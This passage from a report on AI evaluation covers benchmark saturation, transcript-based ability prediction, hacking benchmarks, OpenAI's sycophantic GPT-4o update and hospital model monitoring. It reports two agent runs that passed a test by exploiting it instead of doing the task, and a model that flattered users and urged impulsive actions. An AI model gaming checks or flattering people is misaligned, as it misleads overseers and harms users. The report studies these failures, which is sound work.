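|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 2 times | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 times | Pass | 1.0 |
| 5 seconds | 16 times | Pass | 2.0 |
| 1 second | 80 times | Pass | 3.0 |
| 5 seconds, wrong results | 16 times | Fail | 0 |

Without the upper limit of 3, the one-second version would score 3.16. The limit is a convention that keeps one task from dominating the average. In a benchmark of code speedups, the expert made one program only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a limit, that task alone would have supplied a third of the total score.

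Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a real task of this kind. Its test measures how long the agent's query takes, compares the time with a threshold, and then discards it. The researchers reran 13 such tasks and kept the measurements, using four models and three attempts per task, for about $115. Three of the models tied on passes. On one task, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and both had unusual measurements that a reviewer could have followed up.

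The rerun included so few attempts that it is better evidence of large differences on single tasks than of an overall ranking. Graded scoring also suits only some kinds of work. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Bug fixes and written reports have no natural equivalent of running time. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning contests, pass-or-fail scoring still separated the top models, and did so better than graded scoring.

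A pass also hides differences in cost, which exist for every task. Among the leading Terminal-Bench agents with published prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The researchers want benchmarks to report cost separately, because a score that combined it with quality would mostly rank the agents by price.

### What transcripts of solved tasks can reveal

Agents also leave transcripts, which record their reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether differences between models that solve the same tasks show up in these transcripts.

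The researchers used past results to simulate saturation. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for predicting the abilities of the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it. From these easy tasks, the researchers kept only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so that the predictions couldn't rely on whether a model had succeeded. The predictions were for each newer model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks, which the researchers measured with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together.

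They compared four methods with a baseline that assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models. One method used measurable features of the text, such as length. Another turned each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content. In the other two, a judge model either scored one transcript at a time or compared two and judged which came from the more capable model. The table gives the average squared error for 16 newer models, where lower is better.

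| Method | All fields | Science | Math | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Text features | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Numerical representation | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Judging one transcript | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Comparing two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs cut the overall error by a factor of 5.3. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and hacking, where transcripts show an agent's steps, but not in science or math. For hacking, hiding tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. In coding, the method also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

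The method failed on reasoning models, which developers introduced in early 2025 and which work through a problem at length before answering. It badly underestimated their ability in math, with an average error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. Leaving out the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. This is a serious weakness for early deployment, because people have the least experience with new types of model.

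The harder tasks in the study also came from the same fields as the easy ones, so the results suggest that transcripts can be used to predict how well a model will do on harder versions of the same kind of work. Transcripts can't reveal an ability that the tasks don't require. A transcript of a bug fix, for instance, contains little evidence about whether the model can write a safe discharge summary. Pairwise judging can therefore keep a saturated benchmark useful, but it can't replace a metric for abilities the benchmark doesn't test.

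### Hacking tests in 2026

Language models have recently improved at hacking faster than evaluators could replace their tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in late 2025 that AI performance on security tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend too, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*.

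Capture-the-flag tests were among the first to saturate. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites a score of 93 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. In the April 2026 model card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges the company ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic called the test "no longer sufficiently informative". The company had also found grading errors that marked some successful answers as wrong, so even a simple comparison with a hidden flag needed checking.

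Newer tests use flaws from real software. The table combines descriptions from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) with the best scores that *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found in August 2026.

| Test | Tasks | Scoring | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Pass or fail | 93% |
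| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in real software | Pass or fail | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in a browser component | 16 levels of progress | About 70% |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in several kinds of software | Pass or fail | 35% in six hours |

These percentages overstate the room for improvement. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its tasks are possible.

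The choice of test affected a public argument about Claude Mythos Preview. Some people doubted that it was a major advance because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturated, and that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. The released version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were new and still had room for higher scores. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

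Evaluators have also built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, with their safeguards switched off, these two models had solved the hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The range can distinguish those two models from an older one, but its final result can't show which of the two is better.

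Harder tests take money and time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Some outside testers also told Axios that their time with a new model before its release has shrunk from weeks to days. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin wants the next tests to resemble real networks and record how much effort an attack takes.

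People also have to examine the results of a new test. Anthropic built one from 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with half credit for partial success. Its staff analyzed the successful runs and found that almost all relied on the same two flaws. The test was much narrower than one would expect from 50 groups, so the company added a version without those two flaws. Anthropic also gave outside partners an early copy of Claude Mythos Preview for open-ended testing.

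Expert judgment mattered most in assessing how well models find unknown flaws in software. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used reports from people who had run Mythos Preview on their own software. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. It had found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

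Epoch AI also found that the number of serious published flaws at 21 large organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the increase could come from more searching as well as a better model. Expert reports and disclosure counts could show that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but not how much better it was than its predecessors at the same cost.

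## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the testers who were overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI had good test results for a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

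The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback solved only part of the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI kept it for its gains in math, science and coding. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They also report that company leaders had an earlier warning in March, when they received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person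 ever had.

### What the checks before release found

OpenAI used four kinds of check on a new version.

| Check | Method | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talk freely with the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off, and some disliked its tone and style |
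| Safety tests | Mostly attempts to get harmful help, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small user trial (A/B test) | Some users receive the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it, and came back more often |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although tests for it already existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) came with public code and data. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and in February 2025 members of its model behavior team said they wanted to eliminate "empty praise", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. It had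 not taken the last step in making a metric, which is to put it into routine use.

Accounts differ on how vague the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team objected to the model's excessive validation and its tendency to prolong conversations. If this is right, the testers had identified the problem and lacked only a metric to weigh against the positive results.

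### Why user approval hid the fault

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then tested the updated model with a small group of users and judged it partly by the same kind of rating.

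Suppose an update makes answers more flattering, which raises approval by 5 points, and less useful, which lowers it by 2. Approval rises by 3 points overall, so the new version earns a higher reward in training and wins the user trial, even though its answers are worse. A larger trial would measure the 3-point gain more precisely but would not reveal the problem. The training signal and the trial both depend on approval, so the trial is not an independent check on the training.

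*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with two experiments involving 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read an AI response to a hypothetical conflict, and in the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, they rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality. After the live chats, participants who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They were also more willing to use the chatbot again, so sycophancy can raise return visits, another of OpenAI's measures.

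More flattery does not always win more approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people discussed policy or worked on emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a separate test in which a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to be objective was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the default 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed a small difference. Still, the results suggest that users may rate a frank model lower even when they don't rate a more flattering one higher.

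A small trial is also poor at detecting rare but serious harm. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to measure a change in how the model treats them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that small trials leave wide margins of error for rare problems.

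Ratings can still help reviewers decide what to read. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but a thumbs-up may mean only that the user liked the answer. The same caution applies to user feedback in hospital tools, such as Stanford's ChatEHR.

### Whether to hold a release on a hunch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) has some sympathy with the decision to launch. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and almost all of them were strong. Many models feel odd, and testers can talk themselves into believing that an odd one is good or bad. If every such feeling blocked a release, users would wait longer for real improvements.

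This case is well known because the testers were right. The public accounts give no count of the times they felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable their hunches are.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, nevertheless considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and user trials override the testers' warning. The strongest reason to agree is that the good results had little bearing on the testers' complaint. A sycophantic model can still solve equations, write code and refuse to help a criminal, and it may well please more users in a trial. OpenAI could therefore have expected much the same results whether the testers were right or wrong. When metrics and testers disagree, it helps to ask which metrics would look worse if the testers were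 right. If none would, the metrics are no reason to dismiss the warning.

A hunch can also justify a short delay without justifying cancellation. Suppose that a two-day delay costs 1 unit, a bad release costs 20, and two days of checking would reveal the fault. If p is the probability that the hunch is right, the delay is worthwhile when:

20p > 1, or p > 0.05

On these assumptions, the testers need to be right only a little more than one time in twenty. If they warn about every release and are nearly always wrong, p may fall below that level. A company can estimate p by recording each warning and whether it proved right. Canceling an update would require much stronger evidence, because it gives up all the update's benefits.

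### Turning a hunch into evidence

A report form would make a vague warning easier to act on. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) divides people's informal comparisons of models into what they test and how they judge the answers. A form could ask for both, along with the exact prompt and answer, how often the problem occurs, and whether the previous version has it too. A tester might then write "it praised a hopeless business plan in four out of five attempts" instead of "it feels off". Users supplied examples like this soon after the launch. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

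Naming the suspected fault lets other testers look for it and makes it easier to find an existing test. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* includes a suitable test, in which a model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of math, then gives feedback again when the prompt also includes what the user thinks of the work. If the feedback is kinder when the user likes the work, the model is responding to the user as well as the work.

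A short follow-up probe could then have compared the new version with the old one. Suppose staff write 200 messages in which a user asks for an opinion on a bad idea, and the old version praises 20 percent of the ideas while the new one praises 40 percent. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.045

The 20-point gap is more than four times the noise. One person spending a minute on each answer could read all 400 in under seven hours, ideally without knowing which version produced them.

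In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asks what a test for sycophancy would have shown. Because the March version was already sycophantic, comparing the two versions might have found only a modest difference, so the test also needed an outside standard. Cheng and colleagues took theirs from a Reddit forum, using 2,000 posts whose writers the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. A similar test could have raised concerns about the March version too.

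### Which promises OpenAI carried out

OpenAI promised changes to its tests, its training and the way it decides on releases. The evidence for them is uneven:

- **Testing for sycophancy.** OpenAI promised to add a test to its release process, which would turn the failure into a check on later versions. It published scores in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The GPT-5.1 card, three months later, had no separate sycophancy score.
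- **Blocking launches over behavior.** OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even without a perfect measure. By 2026, it had blocking tests before staff could use a new model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But the alignment tests it describes mainly cover deception and breaking restrictions, so they don't show that sycophancy could stop a launch.
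- **Using feedback differently.** In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It gave no details of the change and was still tracking whether users returned.
- **Explaining updates.** OpenAI promised to describe the known limitations of even subtle updates. The GPT-5.1 card does include results that were worse than before.
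- **Personality choices.** By late 2025, users could choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality.
- **More testing by people.** OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates and promised to give spot checks more weight. The GPT-5.1 card mentions neither, and outsiders can't tell from test scores whether testers now have more influence.

The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

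A worse score on a metric does not necessarily stop a launch either. On OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, where higher is better, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, down from 0.986 for the version it replaced. Early results from the user trial also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate. Unlike in April, the company knew about the possible fault and published the numbers.

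### How developers now measure sycophancy

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy itself, rather than user approval, on both a fixed test and a sample of real conversations. On the fixed test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early user trials, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

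But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The training score and the release test may miss the same kinds of flattery, just as the approval ratings did. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that this kind of training could eventually make sycophancy subtler. A useful safeguard would be to have people read a random sample of conversations without seeing the scores.

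Sycophancy also takes several forms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests separately whether a model changes its answer when a user objects, whether it repeats the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image instead of giving frank advice. A model could do well on one test and badly on another.

Sycophancy rates also vary by topic. Anthropic studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

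OpenAI has also developed tests for related harms that build up over a long conversation. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an October 2025 update and added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. At first, the new tests used fixed conversations and graded only the last response. By May 2026, they used a simulated user who reacted to each answer, and they graded every response. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says this method was particularly useful where earlier tests had become saturated.

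## A proposal to monitor hospital models by capability

A hospital that buys a language model has no control over the model's training or release tests, and its staff may use it for dozens of tasks, from drafting discharge notes to translating instructions for patients. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, proposed that hospitals monitor the capabilities these tasks share, such as summarization, instead of each task separately. They posted the proposal in November 2025, and a revised version, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. It includes advice for the period when a new ability has no automated test.

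### Why older monitoring expects decay

Most earlier hospital AI models each predicted one thing, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train such a model on the records of particular patients, and some of the patterns it learns hold only for them. Its predictions get worse as patients and treatments change, so hospitals monitor each model for this expected decline.

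Conditions can change suddenly, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before each health system's first case to 21 percent three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients may have been sicker.

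Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals can't assume the same kind of decay in general language models. These models weren't trained for one task in one group of patients, and most clinical work probably already differs from their training text. A change in a hospital's patients is therefore not a departure from a population the model was fitted to. Performance can still vary when medical knowledge advances, staff change their prompts, or the hospital connects the model to different software. The researchers also expect the model to behave differently across patient groups in ways that are hard to predict.

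They slightly overstate the contrast. They write that the older predictors "will always degrade", but *High Time for Pathology AI* calls decay a risk rather than a certainty, citing a study that found it in 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset. Language models can also get worse as their users change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on prompts from one period with models trained on prompts from a later one. On the later prompts, the models trained on earlier prompts lost more often as the gap between the periods grew. However, a model trained on a particular set of prompts resembles the older predictors more than a general model bought from a vendor does.

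Outdated knowledge is a more direct concern. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were less accurate on recent medical guidelines than on older ones. The decline was gradual, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. A vendor can also change the model without telling the hospital. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends distinguishing such updates from local changes, including changes in patients, because the two may need different checks. Hospitals therefore still have to watch for declines caused by outdated knowledge and vendor updates, as well as by changes in patients.

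### Ten capabilities and nine things to check

The 2025 version lists eight capabilities. The revised version has ten, in three families:

| Family | Capabilities | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content transformation | Summarization, information extraction, classification, simplification, translation | Discharge notes, medical coding, sorting patients' messages |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, information retrieval | Decision support, literature search |
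| Governance | Factual and clinical alignment, safety and refusal guardrails, monitoring of language and tone | Checking another model's facts, blocking unsafe answers |

A task can use several capabilities. An insurance appeal, for example, requires both summarization and clinical reasoning.

For each capability, hospitals choose from nine dimensions of performance. Kellogg and colleagues list human review as a way of measuring six of them:

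| Dimension | Measures that need human labels | Automated measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality and accuracy | Experts count factual errors in a sample | Judge models, medical knowledge benchmarks |
| Reasoning | Expert review | Judge models, reasoning benchmarks |
| Style | Expert review | Readability scores, judge models |
| Sycophancy and refusal | Expert review | Judge models, sycophancy benchmarks |
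| Robustness to changed inputs | Expert review | Overlap scores, judge models, text statistics |
| Toxicity | Expert review | Judge models, toxicity and bias benchmarks |
| Equity | None listed | Other metrics, compared across groups of patients or specialties |
| User preference | None listed | Amount of editing, acceptance rate |
| Process | None listed | Cost, computation, response time |

The automated measures for the first six cannot yet fully replace human review. The researchers caution that many dimensions still need human review and expert reference answers, and that a hospital must validate a judge model separately for each dimension the model grades.

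Measuring equity and user preference also takes more human work than the table suggests. To compare accuracy between groups of patients, a hospital needs enough labeled outputs from each group. Acceptance rates have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, since a busy doctor may accept a flawed draft unchanged. Only the process measures don't require a person to judge the output.

The framework marks which dimensions have priority for each capability. Accuracy has priority for every capability, but reasoning has priority only for clinical reasoning and information retrieval. There are 53 priority pairs of capability and dimension, counting the governance family as one capability, and the framework lists human review for the dimensions in 30 of them. If experts read 50 outputs for each of those 30 pairs and spent three minutes on each output, one round would take 75 hours for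 a single model. It could take 20 hours if they judged every dimension in the same reading and still spent three minutes per output.

### Automated screening, then human review

Kellogg and colleagues think checking all these measures by hand for every model is infeasible, so they recommend two tiers. In the first, judge models and existing metrics screen outputs frequently and at low cost. In the second, people review the flagged cases, which happens less often but shows more clearly what went wrong. People also have to "audit the auditor" by periodically checking the judge models.

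The revised version adds a "lite" tier for hospitals with few resources. They would monitor only the main safety guardrails and summarization, using simple sampling and manual review. The lite tier is probably also the more realistic starting point for a larger hospital with a new tool, because it doesn't require a validated judge model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that an unsafe output can get through without human review if the first tier misses a fault. Hospitals can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the outputs that the judge model passed. The sample size should depend on how accurate the judge is for the fault in question.

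### Starting by hand when an ability is new

Kellogg and colleagues predict that automated metrics for new abilities "will lag behind capability emergence, requiring more intensive initial manual oversight". They expect this early monitoring to resemble the older task-by-task approach, in which each task has its own measures and displays. Once suitable metrics exist, the hospital can add the ability to its shared monitoring.

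They give no data for the prediction, but omissions in patient summaries fit it well. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five unsupported statements. Most research on automated checks had nevertheless concentrated on unsupported statements, which are easier to check because a program can compare each one with the record. To find an omission, a program must first work out which of the hundreds of sentences in the record matter. Clinicians usually found omissions by reading, although some automated detectors existed.

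Hospitals were already using several tools that summarize records when Lin and colleagues published their detector in November 2026. The detector learned from 5,000 past hospital stays which sentences in the record clinicians had reflected in their own summaries. It ranks the sentences in a new stay's record by how likely a clinician is to include them. A judge model then flags any of the top 100 that the AI summary doesn't cover.

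Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. The detector costs 3 to 13 cents per summary, so a hospital could afford to run it on every one. The test doesn't show how many omissions the detector missed, so the detector can't replace reading a sample of summaries in full.

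The detector also depended on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were widely used. A hospital that starts using a model for something its staff never did has no such archive, so it would probably have to rely on manual review for longer.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend several arrangements for finding and handling new abilities:

- An internal team follows the literature on new abilities, ways to monitor them and solutions to known problems.
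- Developers, informatics staff and clinicians have a route for reporting gaps in capabilities. The hospital also keeps a channel for errors that people happen to notice and requires reports of critical harm.
- The hospital sets rules for adding a new capability family to its monitoring dashboard.
- It decides which models to assess first, since money and computing power are limited.

The reporting route is likely to matter most in the first weeks. A team that reads papers will learn about abilities others have studied, but a nurse or doctor may be the first to notice that colleagues are using a tool for something new. Staff may also write their own prompts and keep them private. The researchers suggest encouraging them to come forward by offering recognition and help building the new use into the patient record system.

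They also recommend keeping example inputs from every task and a shared record of errors and solutions. When a fault appears in one task, staff can run the examples from the other tasks to check for it there. A hospital can start this collection on the first day of use, before it has any metric.

### Pooling errors across tasks

The main argument for monitoring by capability is that a fault may be too rare to notice in any one task. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarize hospital stays, write notes from recorded visits and draft discharge instructions. Each task has a few reports of missing information. The hospital sees a clear problem only after combining the reports. The problem occurs when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes all three tasks.

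Suppose reviewers read 400 outputs from each task. Past experience suggests that 1 percent will have an omission, so they expect four per task, but they find eight. If omissions occur independently, the probability of finding at least k when λ are expected is approximately:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!  (summed from i = 0 to k − 1)

For one task, k is 8 and λ is 4, which gives a probability of about 5 percent. A hospital that monitors 20 tasks would see a result like this about once per round even if nothing had changed. For the three tasks together, k is 24 and λ is 12, and the probability falls to about 0.15 percent. The error rate is still 2 percent, but chance is a much less plausible explanation.

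Pooling can also hide a fault in one task. For example, the first two tasks might have the expected four omissions each while the third has ten, perhaps because someone changed its prompt.

| Omissions in the three tasks | Chance probability for the worst task | Chance probability for all three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 and 8 | 5% | 0.15% |
| 4, 4 and 10 | 0.8% | 6% |

If the hospital investigates whenever the probability is below 1 percent, it will catch the shared fault only by pooling the tasks and the local fault only by checking each task separately. Pooling more tasks makes the local fault harder to detect. If nine of ten tasks were normal, the pooled count would be 46 where 40 are expected, and a count at least that high occurs by chance about 19 percent of the time.

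The hospital should therefore run both kinds of check on the same reviewed outputs, which requires no extra reading. Three checks on single tasks and one on the pool, each with a 1 percent threshold, would together raise a false alarm in at most about 4 percent of rounds.

Drug regulators face the same choice when they look for side effects in reports from doctors and patients. Their standard vocabulary has more than 80,000 terms. *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms* explains that analysts often have to group similar terms, such as different names for infectious hepatitis, to detect a problem. But *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* warns that groups can be too broad. If analysts count gastrointestinal bleeding under "gastrointestinal diseases", they may miss a drug that causes bleeding.

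"Summarization" may be too broad a group in the same way. Omitting a detail from a discharge note is a different kind of mistake from omitting one from a patient leaflet, where writers often leave out detail on purpose. *CardioBench* (2026) tested seven models on 13 heart-care tasks and gives some reason for caution about broad averages. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score but came first in only six tasks. The tasks cover several capabilities, though, so the result doesn't show how much performance varies between two summarizing tasks.

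The calculation also needs an expected error rate, which a hospital won't have for a new ability until people have reviewed enough outputs. And it assumes errors are independent. If one patient's unusually long record causes omissions in several documents, large error counts will occur by chance more often than the formula predicts.

Finally, the tasks should run on the same model. Kellogg and colleagues intend hospitals to monitor each model separately, and to check related models when they find a fault in one. A hospital that buys its note-writing tool and its record summarizer from different vendors may have fewer tasks to pool than their example suggests, and may not know which models the tools use.

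### A framework without a trial

Kellogg and colleagues analyzed no datasets, and their example of the three summarizing tasks is hypothetical. Their work therefore doesn't show whether monitoring by capability finds more faults than monitoring by task, or finds them sooner. A hospital could test this by applying both methods to the same outputs for several months and comparing the faults each finds per hour of staff time.

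The framework also doesn't specify how often to check or how many errors should trigger action. The researchers expect hospitals to work this out with experience and with help from the field of quality control. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes numbers, such as a formal review when people override more than 15 percent of a judge model's verdicts. For early deployment, the most important missing number is how many outputs people should read before a hospital relies on automated screening.

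Cost is another obstacle. In the revised version, Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that the computing and specialist staff may be too expensive for some hospitals, and that the supply of human labels limits how quickly hospitals can validate new metrics. They hope that hospitals will share benchmarks and fault reports. Hospitals could do this without exchanging patient data, but would need to record their use of models in a common format.

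Some uses, such as recommending treatment without a clinician checking each recommendation, would stay outside the shared system and need their own clinical testing and monitoring. The researchers expect these uses to be a minority. The exception is sensible because a single error could injure a patient, and waiting to pool enough errors would be too slow.

### What US guidance asks of hospitals

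The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and patient advocates, issued guidance in September 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers all kinds of AI tools and organizes monitoring by tool.

Before buying a tool, hospitals should ask the vendor how it was tested and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents local conditions. Once the tool is in use, they should test it regularly, compare its outputs with known values, track relevant outcomes and maintain a dashboard. They should also name the people responsible for monitoring and arrange for vendors to tell them about updates, since an update may require an unplanned check.

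Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI ties the frequency of checks to risk. Hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often, while periodic checks are enough for tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". A discharge summary is documentation, but the next doctor may base a prescription on it, so a hospital would be wise to treat its summarizer as a clinical tool. The guidance sets no sample sizes and doesn't tie the frequency of checks to how new a tool is, so hospitals have to decide how much extra manual review to do in the first months.

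Hospitals should also treat harm or near misses involving AI as patient safety events and report them confidentially to an independent organization. Such reports could reveal faults too rare for any one hospital to recognize.

The guidance is voluntary. CHAI (2026) followed it in May with more detailed playbooks, which more than 150 health AI leaders helped develop. Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that covers five areas, including monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification applies to how a hospital manages AI and does not validate individual tools.

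## ChatEHR at Stanford, where users decide the task

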